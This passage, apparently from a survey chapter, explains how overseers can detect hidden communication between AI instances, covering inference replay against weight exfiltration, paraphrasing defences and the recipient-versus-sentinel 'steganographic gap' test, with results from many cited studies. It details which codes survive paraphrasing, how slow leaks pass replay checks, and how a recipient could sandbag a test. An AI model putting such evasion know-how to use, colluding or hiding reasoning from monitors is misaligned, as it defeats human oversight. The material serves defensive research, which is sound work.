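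Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check on this basis to detect an intruder on a company's servers who steals a model by hiding its weights, the numbers that define it, in ordinary replies to users. The company logs each prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records and runs the same model over each prompt and reply. At every position, it works out which token the seed should have produced, given the text that actually came before, and compares it with the token in the reply. Because the reply already exists, the server can check all positions in one pass, whereas generating the reply again would take several times as much computing time. Using the actual preceding text also prevents one mismatch from throwing off the rest of the comparison.

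The match is never quite perfect, because computers round the results of their arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt, with no random sampling, produced 80 different replies. In the paper's own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was the same, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. This was enough to detect a provider that had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model, with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens.

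An intruder can hide data only in the near-ties, where the check would accept more than one token. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an intruder who did this with Qwen3-30B, an open model, could send less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, with the check producing under 1% false positives. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The slowdown depends on what users ask. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that hostile prompts reduced it from 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold.

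Someone still has to decide how many mismatches are too many. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured mismatches on four untampered open models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm at the first one would be useless. They also tested the token-by-token rule of Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine results over time. When they raised the alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous, it went off on 98% to 100% of benign sequences of 250 replies.

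The new test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the reply contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and by a factor of 1 or less otherwise. The factor depends on how often such mismatches occur in trusted traffic. An innocent server's score should not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the trusted traffic limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%, however long the test runs. The watchdog can therefore check the score after every reply and keep accumulating evidence, which an ordinary test with a fixed sample size does not allow.

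Against an intruder who did not know the seed, the test raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. It detected the intruder in all 1,000 simulated sequences for each model and raised no false alarms. The sequences were resampled from a much smaller set of replies, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server software are unchanged since calibration.

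Replay limits large thefts much better than it limits small signals. An intruder who knew the seed could confine the changes to near-ties, and some slow leaks then went unnoticed for all 250 replies. On Qwen3-30B, the test missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token. That rate is very low for stealing a terabyte, but this model's leak-free replies averaged about 280 tokens. A reply of that length would leak about eight bits, more than Ghanem's colluders would need for a round.

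A clean replay shows that the tokens came from the stated model and its recorded random numbers, apart from this small allowance. It largely rules out tampering with the sampling, including perfectly secure schemes that depend on controlling it. This holds only if the logs are trustworthy and the intruder cannot predict which replies the company will check.

A signal that the model itself produces passes the check. Suppose training has taught an instance to write "large" to signal yes. Given the same prompt and seed, the trusted copy computes the same high probability for "large" and picks the same word. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence when a model gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour, and the same limit applies to two instances that signal through word choice. A watchdog that suspects such a pair can use replay to rule out the server software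 as the cause of the odd wording, but it must then look for the cause in the model or its prompt.

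## Paraphrasing: destroying a hidden channel and watching what changes

A watchdog that cannot find a code by studying the messages can alter them and see whether the instances still coordinate. If the prisoners' warden rewrites each letter in his own words, a signal that depends on the choice between "big" and "large" is lost, even if he never suspected those two words. For AI instances, another model, the paraphraser, can rewrite each message to keep its meaning and remove anything hidden in its form.

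Paraphrasing also disrupts perfectly secure codes. No test of the text can detect these codes, but the recipient still needs the exact words to decode them.

An operator can use a paraphraser as a defence or as an experiment. As a defence, it rewrites every message, so nobody has to know whether any of them hid something. As an experiment, it rewrites only some messages, and the watchdog compares how well the instances coordinate with and without the rewriting. If rewriting reduces coordination by more than it would if the messages hid nothing, this is evidence that the instances were passing information through the wording of their messages.

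Paraphrasing works best as a defence when it covers every message, but measuring its effect requires leaving some messages unchanged for comparison. The suspected channel therefore stays partly open during the experiment.

### How much survives a rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, proposed paraphrasing as a defence for language models and measured how much hidden information survives it. They were worried about a model that hides reasoning steps in an answer and reads them back later, but the measurement is the same if another instance reads them.

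In one experiment, programs hid a random string of bits in an answer, passed the answer to a paraphraser and then tried to recover the bits. One program encoded four bits by opening the answer with one of 16 stock phrases. Another encoded six bits by having the model mention its age, a number from 0 to 63. A third hid 30 bits as six characters, which the model usually worked in as an invented acronym or name. GPT-4 wrote many of the answers and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The paraphraser was deliberately the weaker model, because one that can read the code might preserve it.

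Suppose the hidden message has n bits and the recipient recovers it exactly in a share f of cases. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the information that gets through, in bits per answer, as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

With 16 phrases, a recipient who guesses is right one time in 16, and C is zero. A recipient who is right half the time gets about 1.05 bits, not two, because they can't tell which half is right. The formula treats every message that does not arrive whole as completely scrambled, so it underestimates how much information is carried by codes that often deliver part of a message.

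Before rewriting, some of the codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, nearly all of them carried fewer than two bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about three bits per kilobyte of text. They consider this too little to make hidden reasoning very useful. But colluders like Ghanem's need only one to three bits per round, so the result is less reassuring against them.

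Invented acronyms were among the codes that got the most information through, because the paraphraser could not distinguish them from real ones. If the recipient and the paraphraser each detect the hidden message independently with probability q, about nq(1 − q) bits of an n-bit message survive. Even if both detect it 90% of the time, a 30-bit message leaks 2.7 bits on average. Penalising answers that looked suspicious helped against the crudest version. A more careful version, which hid nothing whenever the answer would look suspicious, still got about two bits through.

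At the time, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers as a defence added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. On maths problems, the rewritten answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but on open-ended instructions their quality score fell by 8%.

A weaker paraphraser also has to leave unchanged whatever it does not understand. For example, if it cannot tell whether a program depends on the order of two function calls, it has to keep that order, even though the order may be a signal. This is a serious gap when instances exchange code.

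Codes that develop under pressure may be harder to remove than codes a researcher fixed in advance. Anwar and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), in which Mathew and colleagues found that hidden signalling nobody had designed could emerge when they trained models against an overseer. Such signalling can survive paraphrasing if the training rewards signals that get through. Agents can also adapt without further training. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting disrupted hidden channels that agents had already established, but pairs whose messages the experimenters rewrote from the first exchange still learned to communicate. Colluders therefore have a chance to discover what survives if an operator always paraphrases, but not if an experiment starts paraphrasing without warning after the channel has formed.

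### An experiment with two instances

Suppose two instances help run a purchasing department. One summarises the bids and the other picks a supplier. The watchdog suspects that the summaries carry a hidden recommendation for one supplier. All the numbers in this example are invented.

For each purchase, the watchdog tosses a coin to decide whether to pass on the summary as written or paraphrased. Without random assignment, the paraphrased cases might happen to be the harder ones. If the instances remember earlier purchases, the watchdog should toss the coin once per session instead, because a signal read in one purchase could influence the next.

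After 400 purchases, the suspected supplier has won 70% of the time with the original summaries and 50% with the rewritten ones. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in such a comparison, is 4.8 percentage points. The 20-point fall is more than four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the paraphraser may have dropped a price or made a delivery date vague, removing an honest reason for the second instance to choose this supplier.

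The watchdog therefore needs a control in which nothing can be hidden. It has the same bids summarised by a trusted model that doesn't know which supplier is under suspicion. It again paraphrases half of the summaries and has the same second instance read them all.

| Author of the summary | As written | Rewritten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected instance | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Trusted model | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

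Rewriting lowers the percentage by five points even when there is no hidden channel to destroy, which leaves 15 points for the hidden channel. The standard error is now 6.9 points, because the estimate depends on four uncertain percentages instead of two. The p-value is about 3%, and the plausible range for the channel's effect is about 1.5 to 28.5 points. If each percentage were based on 50 purchases instead of 200, the same figures could easily be due to chance.

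The subtraction assumes that rewriting harms both authors' summaries equally. This may be wrong if the suspected instance has an unusual style. A paraphraser would probably garble messages as terse as those in the Hugging Face incident more than it would garble a trusted model's full sentences. The control summaries should therefore match the suspect ones in style and length, and somebody should check a sample of the rewrites for mistakes.

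If the watchdog has a guess about where the signal is, it can scramble that feature alone. Roger and Greenblatt used such a control in another experiment. They trained GPT-3.5 to open its answers with one of 18 sentences, each encoding an election year that the model had to infer from a user's biography. The sentence helped the model identify the user's politics, and its answers matched them 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. A version trained to choose the opening sentence at random did no better than answering directly. Both versions used the same sentences, so neither lost content nor an unfamiliar style can explain the difference.

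In the purchasing example, the watchdog could swap "big" and "large" at random, which would hardly change a summary's meaning. It could also swap them every time. If "large" had meant yes, the second instance should then tend to make the opposite choice, which careless rewriting would not normally cause.

### Paraphrasing and retraining

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) paraphrased the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, writes out before it answers. He tested whether the model hid extra reasoning in the wording, which would make it both the sender and the recipient of the hidden content.

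The most direct experiment would be to paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still working. But in early trials, asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on maths by 7%. Reformatting could also lower performance in an experiment with two instances, so it makes sense to include some messages in which only the layout changes.

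Roger instead rewrote finished reasoning and trained new models on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in maths. Roger then took the base model, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning (training that rewards success), and trained one copy on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the reasoning depended on a code in its wording, the second copy should do worse, because its examples no longer contain the code. The two copies did almost equally well.

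This result limits how much hidden reasoning could have contributed only if the paraphraser destroyed a good part of any code. In a reply to comments, Roger assumed that it had broken at least a fifth of the link between wording and reasoning. Hidden reasoning could then have contributed at most about five times the observed gap, or roughly seven percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 points for written reasoning as a whole.

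Anthropic included a test of this kind in its February 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that training on paraphrased reasoning again did not reduce performance. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview evaluation, reports a similar result, with about 86% accuracy on maths after training on either the original or the paraphrased reasoning. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues described Anthropic as the only leading developer to have published a test for encoded reasoning.

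More recent evaluations give the test less prominence. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) don't list it among their sections, though Anthropic may still run it. Both list tests of how well the model can control what appears in its written reasoning. In the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, as among the most capable it has tested at controlling its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

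The test is difficult to apply to two colluding instances. It needs thousands of examples with known correct answers, while a suspected pair may have exchanged only a few hundred messages. It also detects only codes that the model learned during reinforcement learning. As Anwar and colleagues point out, a newly trained copy may fail to learn a code from the examples even if the original model used one. The two copies would then do equally well despite the hidden content.

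### Six planted codes

Anwar and colleagues planted codes to find out how reliably paraphrasing removes them. A model had to summarise a loan application and then, in a separate step, accept or reject the applicant using only the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The summary could not mention nationality, and the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time. To do better, the model had to signal nationality in some other way.

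They trained Qwen3-30B to write and read summaries in six codes, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. A copy of the model without this training then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries in each code under two prompts. In the mild prompt, adapted from Roger's, they told it to standardise the style and keep all the details. In the aggressive prompt, they told it to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the content.

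The table gives the share of correct decisions after each treatment. Guessing would give 50%.

| English applicants / Welsh applicants | As written | Mild rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered lists / lists with dashes | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" / "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active voice / passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
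| Neutral summary / sceptical one that raises invented risks | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Education and work presented as strengths / as weaknesses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild rewrite removed only one of the six codes, the one based on active and passive voice. The aggressive rewrite weakened all four codes based on form. It left a reader of the "employment"/"job" code wrong more often than right. A reader who noticed this could reverse the rule and be right 62% of the time, so a little of the signal remained.

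Neither rewrite had much effect on the two codes that carried their signal in the meaning of the text. A better prompt would not solve this, because a paraphraser that preserves meaning necessarily preserves any signal encoded in it.

These results cast doubt on Roger's assumption that paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of any code. In the loan test, a code raised accuracy from about 70% to 100%. The mild rewrite removed less than a fifth of this 30-point gain for four of the six codes. If paraphrasing were equally weak against a code in Claude's maths reasoning, the limit of seven points would be too low. But Roger's paraphraser was a different model, and maths probably offers fewer ways to hide a signal in the meaning.

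The aggressive rewrite also damaged some of the summaries. For each code, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 originals with their paraphrases. The model judged that the aggressive rewrite had degraded the content in 16% of cases overall and 24% for the "employment" code, compared with 3% for the mild rewrite. Some errors were serious, such as changing $18,742 in annual expenses to $18,742 a month, or "12 years" to "a decade and a half". The same model had written the paraphrases, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

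To see whether such errors affected decisions, the experimenters also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But the aggressive rewrite tended to lose details that counted against an applicant, so accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for applicants who should have been accepted and fell from 67% to 59% for those who should have been rejected. A watchdog that looked only at the second group would have seen an eight-point drop even though there was no hidden channel. The control must therefore measure the same outcome as the main experiment.

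The planted codes were unusually clean, because the model had learned each one from examples chosen to show it clearly. Codes that emerge during ordinary training may be noisier and easier to break. The results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against codes that models develop themselves.

### What a drop means, and what no drop means

Anwar and colleagues conclude that either result of the paraphrase-and-retrain test is ambiguous. If performance drops, the paraphraser may have destroyed a code or something the model needed for legitimate purposes. If performance doesn't drop, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. They prefer to compare the recipient with an outsider, which gave a positive result for all six codes.

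With two instances, the random assignment and the control deal with much of the first problem. If coordination falls by clearly more than it does in a well-matched control, damage from rewriting is no longer a good explanation. The larger drop is then evidence that the wording or layout carried information that the recipient used, but it does not show what the information was or whether anyone meant to hide it. For example, a sender might list the best bid first out of innocent habit. That order could influence the recipient, and a paraphraser that reordered the list would remove the effect.

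Seeing no drop is much weaker evidence. The instances may be signalling through meaning, or through something other than the text, such as when a message arrives. They may also be behaving alike without communicating. In each case, paraphrasing would leave their coordination intact.

The loan results suggest that a negative result can be weak evidence against a code. Three of the six codes lost no accuracy after the mild rewrite. Suppose a watchdog puts the probability that two instances are using a code at one half, and considers all six kinds equally likely. If accuracy doesn't drop after a mild rewrite, that probability falls only to one third. The example is illustrative, because nobody knows how common each kind would be in practice.

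A negative result is more informative if the watchdog tests its paraphraser first. It can plant several known codes in messages like those under suspicion, then check that paraphrasing removes them and that the experiment detects their removal. A negative result is then evidence that the suspected messages don't contain codes of the kinds tested, though they could still contain a kind nobody has thought of.

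### Telling the paraphraser what to look for

Paraphrasing can sometimes disrupt codes carried by meaning rather than wording. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid one bit in each step of a model's written reasoning. A step that warned how the current approach might fail stood for 1, and a step with no such warning stood for 0. An ordinary paraphraser keeps these warnings because they are part of the content. The paraphraser they tested had a description of the pattern and instructions to remove it while keeping the rest of the meaning.

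They compared the two on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with three open models. Each model did its own encoding, paraphrasing and decoding.

| Model | Messages recovered after an ordinary paraphrase | After an informed paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

The informed paraphraser closed much of the channel but not all of it. The messages averaged between four and five bits, so a recipient who guessed the whole message would be right very roughly one time in twenty. Individual bits were wrong 27% to 37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were independent, a sender could cut a 35% error rate to about 17% by sending each bit nine times and having the recipient take the majority, but the message would need nine times as many steps.

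These figures cover one pattern and one set of questions, and paraphrasing results vary widely. When Zhou and May used MiMo to do the ordinary paraphrasing for the other models on a set of maths problems, message recovery fell by 38 points for one model and rose by 29 for another. A watchdog should therefore repeat its experiment with more than one paraphraser.

The watchdog can use an informed paraphraser without decoding anything, as long as it suspects a particular kind of pattern. It can then give some messages an ordinary paraphrase and others an informed one. Because it rewrites both groups, much of the general harm from rewriting should cancel out, and a difference in coordination would point to the suspected pattern.

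When a hidden code is carried by the meaning of the messages, though, the pattern may also affect behavior for honest reasons. A reviewing instance that no longer sees warnings about possible failures will approve more code, even if the warnings had no hidden meaning. More rewriting cannot separate the two explanations, because it removes the warnings and any signal together. The watchdog would have to test whether a capable reader who does not know the hidden code reacts to the warnings in the same way.

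## Comparing what the recipient and an outsider gain from a message

Colluders hide information in a message for its recipient to use, so the message should help the recipient more than it helps an equally able outsider who reads the same words. Anwar and colleagues build a test on this difference. They call the outsider a sentinel, meaning a trusted model that is about as capable as the suspected recipient but does not know the suspected code. The test gives both models the same message and compares what they do after reading it.

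The test needs no sample of innocent text, and it can work even on perfectly secure codes. It depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than how much there is, so a single bit can be enough if it tells the recipient which of two suppliers to choose.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Mutual information is the same whether the reader is the recipient or an outsider. An encrypted letter can contain as much information about an escape plan as the unencrypted one, but most readers cannot use that information. Anwar and colleagues therefore count only the information that a particular kind of reader can use, an idea they take from Xu and colleagues (2020).

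The watchdog first chooses a question with a known correct answer Y. Both readers have the same background X, and Z is the suspect message. U(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can reach from the background alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best it can reach with the message as well. The score can be anything that matters to the watchdog, but it is usually the share of correct answers. Usable information is the improvement:

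I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the recipient's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec. It is 0 if the message helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the recipient.

This example returns to the purchasing department and uses invented numbers. The instance that summarises the bids has seen a confidential file showing which of two suppliers would accept a lower price, and it must not pass this on. The watchdog asks the second instance and a sentinel to name that supplier, first without the summary and then with it. It knows the right answer because it has the file too.

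| Reader | Without the summary | With the summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The recipient gains 40 points and the sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. The sentinel's gain comes from information that anyone could read in the summary, perhaps a careless hint. The other three quarters of the recipient's gain comes from information the sentinel could not extract.

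If each percentage comes from 200 separate cases, the standard error of the gap is about 6.4 points, so a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A five-point gap would need more than a thousand cases per percentage to reach twice its standard error. The normalised gap is also unreliable when the recipient gains little, because its denominator is then close to zero. A watchdog should report both the raw and the normalised gap.

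The gap is closely related to the older measure of security. Suppose the task is to tell whether a message contains a code, half of the messages do, and the recipient can always tell. The sentinel can do no better than the best statistical test of the text. Anwar and colleagues show that the normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between coded and innocent messages, so it grows as the code becomes harder to detect in the text. For a code with a relative entropy of 0.005, the gap is at least 0.95.

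### Experiments with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content that they had planted or trained in, so they knew roughly what result to expect. In each experiment, one model was both sender and recipient. The results show how the gap changes when a code exists, but not how often it would expose two instances that had developed a code on their own.

The simplest experiment involved no decoding. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, other exam questions and a coin puzzle. It then read the original text as the recipient, while another copy of the model, the sentinel, read a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

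The experimenters had to spell out the numbers as words first. When they left digits unchanged, the gap on the maths and exam questions stayed at or below 0.15 even with every word enciphered, because the sentinel could work out the answer from the figures. They also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts and asked whether a text contained one. The gap on this question grew sharply as they enciphered more words, so the same text can hide one fact while revealing another.

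The second experiment used codewords. The puzzle was to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side ended up on top. The experimenters trained three copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. One learned to reason normally. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third learned to write either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails.

The model with four codewords gained 52 points of accuracy from reading its own reasoning. The model with no codewords gained only about 4 points from the same text, a normalised gap of 0.92. The model that knew "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, so its gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29.

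The gap depended on more than the number of codewords the sentinel didn't know. When the model with two codewords was the recipient and the model with none was the sentinel, the gap was 0.70. Here too, the sentinel was missing two codewords, but it knew no others that could help it guess them. When the experimenters made untrained sentinels reason for longer about the "Sun" and "Moon" texts, the sentinels worked out the code more often and the gap narrowed.

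The third set of tests used the six loan-summary codes from the paraphrasing experiment. The recipient was right every time. The sentinel had learned to decide applications from 1,500 ordinary summaries, and it was right about 68% of the time on new ones. This is close to 70%, the highest accuracy possible from an applicant's finances, so a reader who merely lacks the code should trail the recipient by about 30 points.

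| English applicants / Welsh applicants | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | 48% | 52 |
| Numbered lists / lists with dashes | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" / "job" | 73% | 28 |
| Active voice / passive voice | 74% | 27 |
| Neutral summary / sceptical one that raises invented risks | 52% | 48 |
| Education and work presented as strengths / as weaknesses | 72% | 28 |

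(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.) All six codes produced a clear gap, including the two carried by meaning, which paraphrasing could barely affect. Four of the gaps are close to the expected 30 points. The other two are too large, and the reason matters for any watchdog that uses the test.

### A signal that anyone can read

A message can pass on forbidden information without producing a gap. In another version of the loan task, the correct decision was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise Welsh applicants in a positive tone and English ones in a negative tone, without mentioning nationality. The trained model decided 88% of cases correctly from the summaries, and so did the untrained version, which served as the sentinel.

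The trained model gained 11 points from the summaries. The sentinel gained about 22 because it did worse without them, so the normalised gap was −1. Any capable reader can see that a glowing summary favours acceptance, so by this definition nothing was hidden. But the first step had used the summary to pass on the effect of a fact it was not allowed to mention.

A watchdog that looked only for positive gaps would miss this, so it should also check the sentinel's own gain. If an outsider learns much more from a message than the message ought to contain, a human can look for the channel in the text. Such a channel may later become private. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the original version of this experiment, by Farquhar and colleagues, first signalled through tone and moved to a private code after much more training.

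### What the watchdog needs

To run the test, the watchdog must intercept the message and show it to both readers in the same circumstances. This is easy with a model's reasoning about a self-contained problem but harder with a working instance, which may have spent hours reading files and talking to others before the message arrived.

Leaving out part of that history can hide the gap completely. Suppose the hidden bit means "the same supplier as last time" or "the other one", and last time's choice was random. A recipient without that memory learns nothing from the bit, and neither does the sentinel, so the gap is zero. If the watchdog gives both readers the memory, only the recipient can use the bit, and the gap appears. Anwar and colleagues prove that a secret of this kind can exist whenever the background the watchdog provides is incomplete. The missing piece might even be the recipient's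 belief that it is doing real work rather than being tested.

The watchdog must also observe the recipient's response without letting it do harm. For example, it can run the purchasing instance in a sandbox and see which supplier the instance chooses without placing the order. The effect must appear during the test. If the message tells the recipient to do something next month, its behaviour today may be the same as the sentinel's.

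The hardest requirement is choosing the question. A watchdog that asks about suppliers will find no gap if the summaries secretly reveal how an automated scorer works. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a sender can hide something unrelated to all of them. Adding a question can only reduce what the sender can hide, so they recommend a range of questions based on specific threats. Because the result depends on the questions, the test also does not detect harmless hidden content that is unrelated to them. For example, a company may mark its model's text with an invisible identifier. A test of the wording might flag the identifier, but this test would not, because the identifier doesn't help anyone choose a supplier.

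Each question needs a known answer, which limits the test to secrets the watchdog can at least guess at. Anwar and colleagues suggest removing this requirement by looking for any systematic difference between the two readers' responses, but they leave this for future work. This broader test would probably also pick up many differences in style.

A recipient that realises it is being tested may sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder here than in most tests, because a recipient that ignored the message would look suspicious, so it would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing how capable the sentinel is. That seems too optimistic for a simple code, because a recipient that understands both the hidden meaning and the ordinary one can answer from the ordinary one, as an innocent reader would. The watchdog can make sandbagging less likely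 by using the recipient's normal task as the test, so that nothing about the request is unusual.

### False gaps from a poorly matched sentinel

A sentinel that reads badly for any reason will produce a gap, even if the message hides nothing. In a minimal example from Anwar and colleagues, a message is 0 or 1 plus some random noise, and the reader has to say whether the original number was 0 or 1. A recipient who answers 1 whenever the message is above one half is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers 1 is right half the time. The gap is 19 points even though the message contains no code.

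The same thing happened with the code that put headings in capitals or lower case. The sentinel had learned from short, bulleted summaries, but the coded summaries were long and analytical, so it tended to accept everyone and its accuracy fell to 48%. When the experimenters asked it to restate each summary in the sentinel's own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. That reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35, so roughly a third of the original gap was not due to the code.

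Restating the text did not help with the code that used invented risks. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this gap really is larger, because the invented risks mislead the sentinel while the recipient knows to ignore them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. Welsh applicants should have been rejected, so a sentinel that believed the invented risks should have decided more of their cases correctly. Part of the 48-point gap may therefore also come from an unfamiliar style.

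In both cases, the sentinel did much worse on the coded summaries than the 68% it achieved on ordinary ones, although the coded ones still contained the applicants' finances. This is a warning sign, because lacking the code should not make a reader worse at using the rest of the text. A watchdog can check for it by comparing the sentinel's performance on suspect messages and on ordinary messages about similar cases.

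A sentinel may also refuse to take part. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The reasoning described how to plant a flaw in a program so that only a secret input would trigger it, and both readers had to find that input. With 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 when the sentinel was the ordinary GPT-4.1 and 1.00 when it was the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it saw the cipher, possibly because of its safety training, so the larger gap does not show that it was worse at decoding. The watchdog should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

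Even a willing sentinel can gain less from a message than the recipient does when the message contains no code. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave models the reasoning that other models had written about maths problems. Some reasoning helped every reader with little loss, but the most compressed reasoning was of little use to readers below a certain level of ability. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) examines why one model's reasoning helps another, and its explanations include the reader's competence and partial answers in the text.

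Shared experience can have the same effect. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged terse messages that were not in code, but a sentinel without their background would probably have gained much less from those messages than the agents did. A positive gap is evidence that the recipient got something from the message that the sentinel could not, but the sender may not have meant to hide it.

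Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different ability. If the gap disappears with a more capable sentinel, the original one may have been too weak, but a very capable sentinel can also remove the gap by breaking a real code. A gap that persists against strong sentinels is better evidence of a code.

### When the suspects are copies of one model

Another copy of the recipient has exactly the same ability and reading habits, but it is a poor sentinel if the code comes from training that all the copies share, because it can then read the code too. In the coin experiment, the gap was about zero when the model with four codewords was both recipient and sentinel, even though its reasoning was nearly useless to a model without the codewords.

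The gap of 0.92 was measured using a kind of sentinel that a watchdog will rarely have. The sentinel had the same origin as the recipient and had trained on the same puzzle, but without the rewards that encouraged codewords. To produce such a sentinel for a large commercial model, the developer would have to repeat part of the model's training and know which part to change.

Whether a fresh copy can read the code depends on where the code came from. If two instances worked it out during a long exchange, a copy that has not seen the exchange should not be able to read it, which makes that copy a good sentinel. If they relied on an obvious choice, the fresh copy may make the same one. *More than Independent* (2026) describes copies of one model that had to meet on an empty shared wiki without having seen anything the others did. They could meet only by picking the same page title, and some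 did. The paper also cites evidence that copies agree less on harder targets, such as one exact hidden code, so a fresh copy is more likely to share a simple signal than an elaborate one.

An outsider that runs on a different model is less likely to share the code, but it may read the messages less well for innocent reasons. *CoT-X* (2025) tested how well models from two families, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, could use each other's ordinary reasoning. Reasoning was consistently more useful to models from the same family. An outsider from another family could therefore gain less from a message than the recipient does, even when there is no code.

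The evidence on whether models are better at decoding hidden messages from their own kind is mixed. Gemini was far better than the other two models at reading the 158 messages hidden in word lengths. Tailor and colleagues found much the same with 162 texts that hid digits in the first letters of words. Gemini recovered 158 phrases, while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one each. But Gemini had written most of the test texts, so its lead could reflect an advantage in reading its own writing or greater skill in general.

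Tailor and colleagues found no such advantage on messages that followed their assigned code more directly. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 43 of the 45 phrases that Claude hid, while Claude itself recovered 41. Claude recovered 26 of the 27 phrases that GPT-5.4-mini hid, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered all 27. These results measure how well the models decode a known code, so they don't show whether copies are better at guessing an unknown one.

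Further tests show how much of the difference came from knowing where to look. On 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude recovered five phrases with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 to 30. Neither model could correctly extract the digits from any of 12 texts that hid them in word lengths, even with an explanation. When given the digits, GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 12 and Claude decoded 11. A sentinel may therefore fail because it can't count letters reliably, even if it knows the code.

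The watchdog can check whether the sentinel is as skilled as the recipient by planting a known code, explaining it to the sentinel and seeing whether it then does as well. If it doesn't, a gap between the two on the suspect messages would be difficult to interpret.

Choosing a different model does not guarantee that it lacks the hidden associations either. Some evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though the trait is not visible in that output. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 points when both had started as the same model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026)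 found that such transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. These experiments involve training on another model's text, not reading a single message, so they bear only indirectly on the choice of sentinel.

Each choice has its own weakness:

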